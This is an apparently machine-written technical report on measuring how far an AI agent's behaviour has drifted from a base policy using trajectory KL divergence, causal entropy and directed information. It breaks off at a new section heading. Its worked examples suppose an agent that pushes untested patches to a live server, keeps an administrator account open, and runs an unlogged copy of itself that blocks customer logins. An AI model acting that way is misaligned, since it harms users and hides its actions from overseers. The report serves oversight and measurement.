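# Measuring how far an agent's behaviour has moved from a base policy when the environment is random

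## What is measured: trajectories, base policies and the chain rule

An AI agent works on a task in steps. It takes an action, its environment responds, and it chooses its next action based on the response. Developers usually start with an agent whose behaviour they already know, change it through further training or new instructions, and then want to know how far its behaviour has moved. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a single number that compares the runs the changed agent produces with the runs the original would have produced. It is easy to interpret when the agent writes everything in the record of a run. But most agents act in a partly random environment, so the record also includes chance events, and a measure of changed behaviour should reflect only the agent's decisions.

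### Histories, policies and kernels

A language model with access to a terminal might be asked to bring a broken web shop back online. It reads an error log, types a command that restarts the database, and reads the server's reply, which may be a success message or a time-out, depending on how many customers happen to be connecting at that second. The model continues typing commands and reading replies until it declares the job finished or reaches a limit on steps.

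The full record of one such run is its trajectory, $\tau$: the task $x$, then the observations $o$ and the actions $a$ in the order they occurred. The history $h_t$ is everything on the record just before the agent chooses action number $t$:

$$h_t=(x,o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

Two rules generate the rest of the trajectory. The policy $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action given the history, and the environment kernel $K(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each observation given the history and the action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents in this way, with tool calls, terminal operations and code execution as the actions. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) adds that the policy belongs to the model together with its harness, the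 software that builds its prompts and runs its tools. If a harness shows the same model only the last four steps, the probabilities of its next command may change.

The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the reference from which change is measured, and the choice of base varies widely. Zhu and colleagues use the model before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful runs. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, train controllers for simulated robots and use the policy from the previous round of training. Gagliardi and Russo (2020), in *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets*, extract theirs from recordings of cars on test drives.

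### The KL divergence and its uses

Suppose two distributions, $P$ and $P_0$, give probabilities to the same set of outcomes $z$. The KL divergence of $P$ from $P_0$ is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{P_0(z)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, although the log ratio for a single outcome can be negative. If an agent now always does something that the base policy did one time in a thousand, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats or 10 bits. Gagliardi and Russo's definition requires $P$ to give probability zero wherever $P_0$ does. If an agent sometimes does something its base could never do, the divergence is infinite. Swapping the two distributions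 generally gives a different number, so this report always puts the optimized agent first and the base second.

People want this number for two reasons. One is to gauge, and often to limit, optimization pressure, meaning how hard training or selection has pushed behaviour away from where it started. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the score that its dialogue agent is trained to raise, so each nat of departure from a reference policy lowers the score by a fixed amount. Montgomery and Levine instead set a hard cap on the divergence in each round. The other reason is to use evidence about the base policy to judge the optimized agent. If testers have seen almost no harm in thousands of runs of the base policy, a small divergence limits how much more common that harm can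 be in the optimized agent. Montgomery and Levine's cap partly serves this purpose too. They fit a model of the robot's physics to samples taken around the current controller, and the fit holds only near those samples, so the data don't support a controller that moves far from the current one.

### Splitting the total

For agents, the outcomes $z$ are whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product that alternates between the two rules. Let $w(x,o_1)$ be the probability of the task together with its opening observation, and assume it is the same for both agents. Then

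$$P(\tau)=w(x,o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,K(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The base distribution $P_0(\tau)$ has the same form, with $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi$ and, for now, a kernel $K_0$ that may differ from $K$. Runs differ in length, but we can treat a run that stops early as continuing with empty steps, which add nothing.

Divide one product by the other and take the logarithm. The factor $w$ drops out, and the logarithm turns the products into sums:

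$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{K(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{K_0(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}$$

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over trajectories drawn from $P$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each step can stand alone. Take the action at step $t$ and hold its history fixed. Given that history, the optimized agent draws the action from $\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$, so the average log ratio is

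$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h_t)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a\mid h_t)}=D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

This is an ordinary KL divergence between two distributions over the next action. What remains is to average over the histories. The same argument works for each observation, with the history and the action both fixed, and the result is the chain rule for trajectories:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]}_{\text{action terms}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D\big(K(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t)\,\|\,K_0(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]}_{\text{environment terms}}$$

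Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over runs of the optimized agent. The derivation does not require the steps to be independent or the history to be short.

Now suppose both agents face the same environment, so that $K_0=K$. Every ratio in the environment terms is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the terms vanish for any kernel, however random. The only condition is that the same kernel applies to both distributions, which a harness can break by restarting or selecting runs. Lang and colleagues prove the result for conversations and tool use by writing out both products and cancelling the factors they share. This is very useful in practice, because nobody knows the probability that a given server times out at a given second, and the calculation doesn't require it.

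The chain rule also applies within a single action. A command typed by a language model is a string of tokens, or word fragments, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) writes the divergence between two token sequences as a sum of expected per-token divergences. Plain text generation is the special case with no environment randomness. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each transition probability 1, so the trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the model's own choices. A search agent's trajectory contains both text the model generated and passages it retrieved. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sum only over the generated tokens and keep the retrieved passages as context for what the model writes next.

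Small terms can add up to a large total, because a run may contain thousands of them. Sun and colleagues studied a small search model that was learning from a larger one. On tokens the small model had generated, the larger model's log-probability was on average 0.48 lower than the small model's, compared with 0.15 lower in mathematical reasoning. This gap estimates the KL divergence per token from the small model to the large one, so a thousand generated tokens would contribute about 480 nats. Fujikawa and colleagues give an upper bound. If two policies never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the log-probability of any action, the trajectory divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the average number of steps. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 200 steps, the bound is one nat.

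Trained agents can be much further away than that. Zhu and colleagues ran a model on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, before and after reinforcement learning, and scored the runs under both policies. The trained model's individual actions were not very unusual under the base policy, with an average negative log-probability of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the base model's own actions. But the log ratio summed over a whole run was much larger than those averages would suggest, at about 228 on the trained model's successful runs and 26 on the base model's successful runs. Neither figure is quite a KL divergence, because both leave out the failed runs. Averaged over all of the base model's runs, the log ratio estimates minus a KL divergence and should not be positive, so the value of 26 presumably reflects the restriction to successes.

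### The environment still sets the weights

It would be a mistake to conclude from the cancellation that the environment has no influence on the total. The action terms are averages over the histories that the optimized agent reaches, and it reaches them partly by luck. Lang and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting the total as a sum over states, where a state plays the part of a history:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{h}\rho(h)\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

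The weight $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the optimized agent reaches $h$, which is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities. The kernel therefore still appears in the weights, although it no longer appears inside the logarithm.

So the divergence depends on the environment as well as the two policies, and a figure measured in a test sandbox may not hold in production even if neither policy has changed. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, their trained model picked a better action than the base in 42.8% of matched situations, and in 65.7% when the researchers had injected a mistake at the preceding step. This evidence is indirect, because the figures measure the quality of actions and not their probability. But if training changes behaviour mostly after errors, an environment in which more things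 go wrong will put more weight on the histories where the policies differ most.

### A worked example

The broken web shop example can be reduced to one decision. The safe action is to roll back to last week's version, which always has the same result. The risky action is to push an untested patch straight to the live server, which succeeds with probability 0.2. The base policy picks the risky action with probability 0.1, and the optimized agent picks it with probability 0.5. The three possible trajectories are a rollback, a successful patch and a failed patch.

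| Trajectory | Optimized agent | Base policy | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.588 |
| Risky, patch works | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1.609 |
| Risky, patch fails | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1.609 |

The two risky trajectories have the same log ratio, $\ln 5$, whether or not the patch works, because the 0.2 or the 0.8 appears in both columns. Averaging with the optimized agent's probabilities gives

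$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.1\,\ln 5+0.4\,\ln 5=0.51$$

The action term on its own is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, which is also 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. The environment term is 0. A working patch has become five times as common, from 2% of runs to 10%, and the whole of that change comes from the agent choosing the gamble more often. (With the base policy first and the optimized agent second, the figure would be 0.37 nats.)

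Suppose that a successful patch leaves an administrator account open, and the agent must then make a second decision, whether to keep the account or close it. The optimized agent keeps it with probability 0.9, the base with probability 0.1. The divergence at that history is $0.8\ln 9$, about 1.76 nats, but the optimized agent gets there in only one run in ten, so it adds 0.18 and the total rises to 0.69 nats. If both policies instead run on a server where untested patches succeed with probability 0.8, the optimized agent faces the second decision in four runs out of ten. The total is then 1.21 nats, although neither policy has changed and the environment terms are still zero.

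### The mirror case: one policy, two environments

Bandit theory uses the same chain rule with the roles reversed. The policy is shared and the environments differ. In a bandit problem, a learner faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must find the good ones by playing. To prove a limit on how quickly any learner can do this, theorists consider the same learner on two sets of machines that differ slightly, and ask how many plays it takes before the two records look different. In the proof in *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026), the policy factors "are identical and cancel in the log-likelihood ratio", so only the environment terms remain.

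The weights on those terms depend on the policy. Suppose the web-shop agent that takes the risky action half the time runs on two servers, one where patches succeed with probability 0.2 and one where they succeed with probability 0.5. Each risky action contributes 0.19 nats to the divergence between the servers, and the agent takes it in half its runs, so the divergence per run is about 0.10 nats. An agent that always rolled back would generate identical records on both servers and could never tell them apart. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact in a lower-bound proof. Its bandit problems each differ from a common reference in the payout of one machine, so plays of any other machine contribute nothing to the divergence. For environments with many steps, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies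 the same cancellation to one policy in two environments and splits the remaining divergence into terms for the starting state, the transitions and the rewards.

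## Deciding what counts as the agent's action

The environment terms vanish only when everything on the environment's side behaves the same way for both policies. So before adding up the action terms, someone has to assign each entry in the record of a run to the agent or to the environment. Commands typed by the model and replies from the server are easy to assign. With a language-model agent, the harder cases are reasoning that no server reads, work handed to other models, and edits that the surrounding software makes to the model's input.

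In most cases, an entry belongs in the action terms if the change under study, such as further training or a new prompt, could alter its probability given the history. The chain rule holds however entries are divided between the agent and the environment, so reclassifying an entry leaves the total unchanged as long as its term is still counted. The total can be wrong if an entry that the change can affect is assigned to the environment and its term is then assumed to be zero.

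### A model together with its harness

The model and harness that Fujikawa and colleagues count as one agent act on what they call the external history. This is the history $h$ of the previous section, and it leaves out the system prompt, the reasoning, the plans and the summaries. At each step the harness builds the model's input from the external history by its own rule, $C$, and the model then generates a string of tokens $v$ that amounts to some action $a$. The policy is the probability that the pair as a whole issues that action:

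$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{v\,\text{giving}\,a}\;\prod_k q\big(v_k\mid C(h),\,v_{<k}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's next-token probability. The formula sums over token strings because several can spell the same command. Summing over every spelling is rarely possible, so Fujikawa and colleagues mostly score one standard spelling, which they list as a limitation.

This definition lets us compare very different agents, because each is a rule that turns the same histories into action probabilities. Fujikawa and colleagues built twelve harnesses that varied how much old history the model saw, whether it rewrote a plan before acting, and whether it reasoned in writing first. They combined these with twelve models and scored all 144 agents on the same 359 recorded runs.

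Training can change an agent's prompt as well as its weights, which is a strong reason to count the harness as part of the agent. In *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a search agent while a second model rewrites its instructions. The procedure regularly discards the lower-scoring half of the instructions and derives new ones from the rest. Comparing the base and trained weights under one shared prompt would therefore miss some of the optimization.

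The harness can be treated as part of the environment if both agents use the same one and it follows fixed rules, such as keeping only the last four steps of the history. Summaries written by the agent's own model are different, because training can change what they include and later actions depend on them. The simplest remedy is to log each summary and count its tokens as an action.

Harnesses also add text of their own. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to use a search engine, and when the model produces neither a valid search nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text reads like the model's own reasoning, but it belongs with the environment because the harness would insert it for any model that made the same mistake. The format warnings that *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) places in front of terminal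 output also belong with the environment.

### Reasoning and tool calls

The model generates its reasoning tokens, so their probabilities are available, and its commands usually depend on them. Leaving them out properly would require the probability of each command averaged over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute exactly for a real model. On the other hand, the environment never sees this text, and two agents that phrase their thoughts differently may type identical commands. The chain rule shows what counting the reasoning $r$ adds to the divergence for the command $a$:

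$$D(r,a)=D(a)+\mathbb{E}\big[D(r\mid a)\big]$$

The last term is never negative, so counting the reasoning can only raise the total. Suppose the base policy opens its reasoning with one stock phrase 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the optimized agent reverses these frequencies, and the choice of phrase doesn't affect the command. This reversal adds 1.76 nats to the total without changing what the agent does. The larger total is still an upper bound on how far the commands have moved. Most users of the number need such a bound, so reasoning should normally count.

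Leaving reasoning out of the action because training never targeted it would be risky. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to argue about moral questions with its thinking tokens masked from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The paper reports that the thinking still shrank from 392 words to 265, while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078. Each condition had only one training run, but this kind of spillover is not surprising because the same weights produce the thinking and the answers.

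Tool-call arguments are the easiest of the doubtful items to classify, and they should count as part of the action. The name of a tool may reveal little, since the same delete command can remove a temporary file or a customer database. In experiments reported in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026), two ways of preparing an agent for reinforcement learning left different amounts of randomness in its commands. The difference was in the arguments, flags and file paths, so counting only tool names would have missed it.

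The argument for a coarser count is that many differences in wording have no effect. In the simulated back office used for training in *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), the random draw for a fault depends on the tool, the resource and the number of repeats, but not on free-text arguments, so an agent can't change the draw by rewording a request. Merging wordings is safe when they have the same effect on the environment.

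### Sub-agents and simulated users

An agent can delegate part of its work to another model. *ReTool-Video* (2026) pairs a planner with a helper model, the resolver, and leaves both the resolver's output and the tool outputs out of the training loss. The resolver is not trained, so it responds to a given request in the same way before and after the planner's training, and its terms cancel in the comparison with the base policy.

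That reasoning fails when the helper changes as well, most obviously when it is a copy of the agent. In the web-shop example, suppose both agents always pass the choice between rollback and patch to a copy of themselves. If the copy counts as part of the environment, the main agent's action is identical in every run and the measured divergence is zero, because the entire 0.51 nats comes from the copy's decision. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) makes a related point about training an agent whose tokens belong to several roles. Dropping some roles' tokens from the update changes the objective, because those tokens can still affect whether the run succeeds.

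Simulated users usually belong to the environment. *SENTINEL* (2026) treats both user replies and tool responses as observations. This treatment works if the simulator keeps the same model, prompt and settings for both policies. If developers use the agent's own model to play the user and update it during training, the user's replies change with the policy and need their own term in the measure.

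### Temperature and timing

Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. It should count as part of the agent, even though the deployer sets it, because it changes the action probabilities directly. Its effect on the measured distance doesn't cancel when both agents use the same temperature, because their underlying scores differ. Suppose the base policy picks the risky patch with probability 0.1, and that choice is a single token. Halving the temperature squares the two probabilities and rescales them, so the risky choice falls to about 0.012. This moves the agent 0.07 nats from the original without any change to its weights.

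Probabilities computed at temperature 1 are the wrong ones to log for an agent that ran at 0.6. Small temperature differences may not affect performance much, though. Zhang and colleagues raised one agent's temperature from 0.6 to 0.64 to match another's randomness, and no pass rate they report for the comparison changed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

It is harder to decide whether timing belongs to the agent's action or to the environment. Sakib's back office has a tool for waiting, and after a rate limit every call fails until the wait is over, so waiting is an explicit action with a probability like any other. Most delays are not explicit actions. A model that reasons for longer sends its next command later, when the server may be busier, and benchmarks such as the one Zhang and colleagues use enforce wall-clock limits. If the log omits both the reasoning and the time, two agents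 can send the same commands and get different replies, and the difference looks like a change in the environment. Recording time stamps as observations and counting the reasoning tokens removes most of the problem. Hardware speed still affects timing, and Zhang and colleagues held it steady by serving every model in one fixed configuration.

### When the environment terms cancel exactly

To compare trajectory distributions, Sun and colleagues assume that both policies face the same distribution of tasks and the same environment dynamics, that the number of steps is finite, and that the agent takes no action the reference policy could never take. Those assumptions are enough in theory, but a real measurement also needs a complete log with no runs removed.

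Both policies must run against the same environment kernel. Suppose testers recorded the base policy in March, when the database timed out on 2% of calls, and the optimized agent in June, when it timed out on 20%. The environment term is then 0.30 nats per call, or about 3 nats over ten calls. Action terms computed on the June histories still compare the two policies correctly, but the harm rate that testers saw in March no longer describes what the base policy would do in June. Changes to the harness can cause the same problem. An early version of the training code in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) answered a malformed tool call with an error message and let the run continue, while a later version ended the run immediately, so agents measured before and after that change had different environments.

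Users also break this condition if they react to a cue about the agent's identity that is not in the recorded history. For example, a chat window might show a "new assistant" badge beside the optimized agent only, and customers might trust that agent less because of the badge. Their replies would then depend on which policy is running, even when the recorded history is identical. Showing the same badge for both agents fixes this. A customer who recognises the new model from its phrasing does not break the condition, because the phrasing is in the recorded history and the customer would react to it the same way whichever policy produced it.

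The log must cover every channel through which the agent can affect the environment, but it need not contain the environment's whole state. Terminal output shows only part of what is on a machine, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out, and the kernel averages over the rest. That average is the same for both policies as long as only logged actions and chance can change the hidden state. Suppose, though, that each web-shop agent runs a copy of itself in a parallel process that nobody logs. The optimized agent's copy blocks customer logins, and the base agent's copy doesn't. With fewer customers connecting, the database times out less often. The two logs then contain the same commands followed by different rates of time-outs, so the environment terms are no longer zero, even though the difference comes entirely from the agents' own behaviour.

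The base policy must give positive probability to every action the optimized agent takes, or the divergence is infinite. A language model gives every token some probability, so zeros usually come from the software around it. For example, the harness may give the optimized agent a payment tool that the base model lacks. Decoding settings can also create zeros. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "top-p" sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and gives the rest zero. If the base policy runs with that setting, the divergence is infinite when the optimized agent picks even one token that the base policy has dropped.

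Finally, no run may be left out of the log because of its outcome. Zhang and colleagues rerun attempts that end in infrastructure failures, which is sensible when scoring a model. But leaving out the runs in which the server crashed makes it look as if the server never crashes, and an agent can cause crashes by overloading a machine. A later section covers repeated attempts and resets, which make this problem worse.

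### Why tool output stays out of the sum

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, including text that a tool returned. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) distinguishes the environment's true distribution over the next observation from a model's prediction of that observation, which is only an approximation. Adding up the log ratios for all the tokens and calling the result the trajectory divergence overlooks this distinction. The mistake is easy to make because standard software reports token probabilities for the whole sequence.

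Let $p$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities that the optimized and base models assign to a tool's reply $o$. The reply comes from the shared kernel $K$, so the average contribution of one reply to the mistaken sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim K}\left[\ln\frac{p(o)}{p_0(o)}\right]=D(K\,\|\,p_0)-D(K\,\|\,p)$$

This is how much better the optimized model predicts the tool's output than the base model does. It can be positive or negative, but it should be zero because the tool behaves the same way for both models.

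Counting terminal output as the agent's action can cause a large error. Shrivastava and colleagues train agents to predict terminal output as well as to act, and test the predictions on runs that a different, stronger model produced. For a 14-billion-parameter model on one set of tasks, the average negative log-probability of a terminal token fell from 0.24 to 0.07. If those figures are in nats per token, the change would add about 170 nats to the sum for every thousand tokens of terminal output, although the terminals had not changed. The error can also have the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on the agent's own tokens, a common method, made models worse at predicting terminal output. The error would affect the observations, which were about 45% of the tokens in their training runs.

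Current training code mostly handles this correctly. Jin and colleagues exclude retrieved passages from both their KL penalty and the main objective, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) applies its KL term to generated tokens only. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, keeps the returned rows in the model's context but excludes them from the probability ratio and the objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends marking each segment as agent or environment while the run is assembled. Reconstructing the labels afterwards is unreliable, as the first-person sentence in Jin and colleagues' harness illustrates.

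### What the masking experiments tested

Several groups have compared training with and without a mask on tool text. Jin and colleagues trained two base models for 500 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on questions that the models could research in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They then measured the share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets. *ZeroSearch* (2025) ran a similar comparison with a language model simulating the search engine.

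| Experiment | Model | Average score with mask | Average score without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| *ZeroSearch* | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.1 | 34.5 |

The benefit is less uniform than the averages suggest. Jin and colleagues' smaller model did slightly worse with the mask on two of the seven datasets, although they call the masked version consistently better. In *ZeroSearch*, the scores on those two datasets were identical with and without the mask. Neither comparison has error bars, so the 1.5-point gap in the last row could be noise.

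In these experiments the unmasked version rewards or punishes the model for passages it didn't write. Later work tests the gentler approach of training the model to predict tool output as a separate goal. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal runs, either on the agent's tokens alone or on the observations too, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the smaller model solved 7.2% of tasks per attempt with observation training and 5.6% without it. The larger model solved 11.0% with it and 12.3% without it, but when given sixteen attempts it solved 27.0% with it and 23.6% without it.

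Shrivastava and colleagues added the prediction goal during reinforcement learning and roughly doubled two models' success rates per attempt, from 2.70% to 5.17% and from 5.17% to 10.79%. The weight on prediction had to stay small, because at four times the chosen value, training could collapse into runs whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

Learning about the environment may not explain these gains. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the true observations with mismatched ones from similar situations. The trained agents still solved a wider range of tasks over 64 attempts, even when the reward carried no information about the environment.

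All of these experiments test whether masking makes training more stable or more effective, and none test the divergence measurement. Even if models learned more from unmasked tool text, that would be no reason to include the text in the sum. A training mask can also be wrong for measurement. Fan and colleagues train a model that writes its own search results between the markers that would normally enclose a search engine's reply, and they report that masking this text from the loss helps. A measurement of the model's behaviour still has to count the text, because the model chose every word of it.

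## Conditioning each action only on the past: causal entropy and directed information

The log of a finished run includes what the environment returned after each action, but the agent chose each action having seen only what came before. Each action term compares the two policies at the history $h_t$, so it uses only what the agent had seen. If the same actions are conditioned on the whole log instead, a change in behaviour can go completely undetected. Information theory has separate notation for the two calculations, and a well-known method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions is based on the causal version, which conditions each action only on the past.

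### Two ways to condition on observations

Write $a^T$ for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and $o^T$ for the observations $o_1,\dots,o_T$, and count the task as part of $o_1$. The run ends with $o_{T+1}$, the reply to the last action. Causal conditioning multiplies the policy's probabilities one step at a time, and a double bar marks it:

$$\pi(a^T\,\|\,o^T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid a^{t-1},o^t)$$

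Ordinary conditioning, with a single bar, lets every factor depend on the full observation sequence:

$$P(a^T\mid o^{T+1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid a^{t-1},o^{T+1})$$

Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, write the two products side by side. They differ only in how many of the observations each action is conditioned on. The causal form suits agents because they typically cannot observe the future, as *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) notes.

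Suppose an agent picks a bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the environment then echoes the bit back. Before the echo, nothing in the history helps to predict the choice. After it, there is nothing left to predict. Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty as the average of minus the log probability, so a fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit. The causal entropy of the actions applies that definition to the causal product:

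$$H(a^T\,\|\,o^T)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a^T\,\|\,o^T)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(a_t\mid a^{t-1},o^t)$$

The causal entropy of the agent's choice is 1 bit, but the ordinary conditional entropy is 0 bits because the echo reveals the choice. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, show that causal entropy is always at least as large as ordinary conditional entropy, since conditioning on more information never increases average uncertainty.

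Most replies reveal an action only partly. Suppose the web-shop agent, which pushes the risky patch half the time and otherwise rolls back, gets a reply that shows only whether the site is up. The site always comes up after a rollback, and comes up with probability 0.2 after a patch. The causal entropy of the choice is 1 bit, but the average uncertainty about it is 0.39 bits once the reply is known.

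Ordinary conditioning also mixes the environment into what looks like a property of the agent. Given that the site is up, the probability that the agent took the risky action is 1/6 on one server and 0.44 on the server where patches succeed with probability 0.8, although the agent behaves the same way on both.

Conditioning an action on later observations can hide a change in behaviour entirely. Suppose the base policy picks 1 rather than 0 with probability 0.1, the optimized agent picks 1 with probability 0.5, and the environment echoes every choice. The true divergence is 0.74 bits. But given the echo, the chosen action has probability 1 under both policies, so the divergence between the ordinary conditional distributions is zero.

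### The joint distribution in two parts

Causal conditioning on the environment's side works the same way. The kernel's probabilities multiply to

$$K(o^{T+1}\,\|\,a^T)=\prod_{t=0}^{T}K(o_{t+1}\mid o^t,a^t)$$

where the factor for $t=0$ is the probability of the task and opening observation. The probability of the whole trajectory is then a product of two causally conditioned parts:

$$P(a^T,o^{T+1})=\pi(a^T\,\|\,o^T)\;K(o^{T+1}\,\|\,a^T)$$

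Naiss and Permuter (2010), in *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information*, state this rule and credit the definitions behind it to James Massey and Gerhard Kramer. The rule regroups the factors of the chain rule's alternating product so that one part contains only the agent's choices and the other only the environment's responses. The ordinary factorisation, $P(o^{T+1})\,P(a^T\mid o^{T+1})$, is equally valid, but the policy and the kernel affect both of its factors, so nothing cancels when it is used to compare two agents.

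When both agents face the same kernel, its part cancels as before:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a^T\,\|\,o^T)}{\pi_0(a^T\,\|\,o^T)}\right]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_P\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

(The double bar inside $D$ separates two distributions, as usual.) The sum of the action terms is therefore the KL divergence, also called relative entropy, between the two causally conditioned policies.

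Causal entropy measures how close an agent is to acting uniformly at random. If the base policy picks uniformly among $m$ options at every step, each of its factors is $1/m$, and the action terms of the divergence equal $T\ln m-H(a^T\|o^T)$. These terms shrink as the agent's causal entropy rises, and reach their maximum of $T\ln m$ when it is zero.

### Directed information and its conservation law

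The mutual information between two variables is the reduction in uncertainty about one of them from learning the other. It is symmetric, so it can't distinguish an agent that reacts to its environment from one that drives it. Directed information can, because it replaces the ordinary conditional entropy with the causal one:

$$I(o^T\to a^T)=H(a^T)-H(a^T\,\|\,o^T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(o^t;a_t\mid a^{t-1})$$

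Each term measures how much the observations so far improve a prediction of the next action based on the earlier actions. The sum is zero only if the observations never improve that prediction.

Tsur and colleagues trace the idea to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s and applied his measures to the recorded actions of two monkeys. In the pattern he called dictator behaviour, one monkey's actions were less predictable from the shared past, and it influenced the other monkey more than the other influenced it. Massey gave directed information its present form in 1990 while working on communication channels with feedback.

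Mutual information between actions and observations splits exactly into the two directions:

$$I(a^T;o^{T+1})=I(o^T\to a^T)+I(a^T\to o^{T+1})$$

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this conservation law to Massey and Massey (2005). It follows from the two-part factorisation. Mutual information is the average log ratio of the joint probability to the product $P(a^T)P(o^{T+1})$, so we can write that ratio as

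$$\frac{\pi(a^T\,\|\,o^T)}{P(a^T)}\times\frac{K(o^{T+1}\,\|\,a^T)}{P(o^{T+1})}$$

The average logarithm of the left fraction is the information from observations to actions, and that of the right fraction is the information from actions to observations. The law also implies that causal entropy exceeds ordinary conditional entropy by exactly the information from actions to observations, which is one full bit in the echo example.

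For comparison, another agent sees a fair coin toss and types the result. Each of the three agents in the table has one bit of entropy in its actions when we don't condition on the observations.

| Agent | Causal entropy | Ordinary conditional entropy | Observations to actions | Actions to observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a bit, environment echoes it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a coin it has just seen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
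| Web shop, reply shows only whether the site is up | 1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.61 |

All entries are in bits. The echo and the coin have the same mutual information, 1 bit, and the same ordinary conditional entropy, so you can't tell from either quantity which side moved first.

For an agent, the information from observations to actions measures how much its behaviour responds to what it sees. It is zero for a fixed script and for an agent that acts at random. The information from actions to observations measures how much the agent's choices affect what happens next. Tiomkin and Tishby look for the least information from environment to agent that still achieves the highest reward, which would tell a designer how much information the agent's processor must handle. They also look for the policy that maximises the information from actions to the environment, on the theory that an agent with a lot of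 influence is ready for whatever target it later receives.

Neither direction measures competence. The coin-copying agent scores one bit even though copying the coin is useless, and it would score the same if it always typed the opposite of what it saw.

### A base policy that ignores observations

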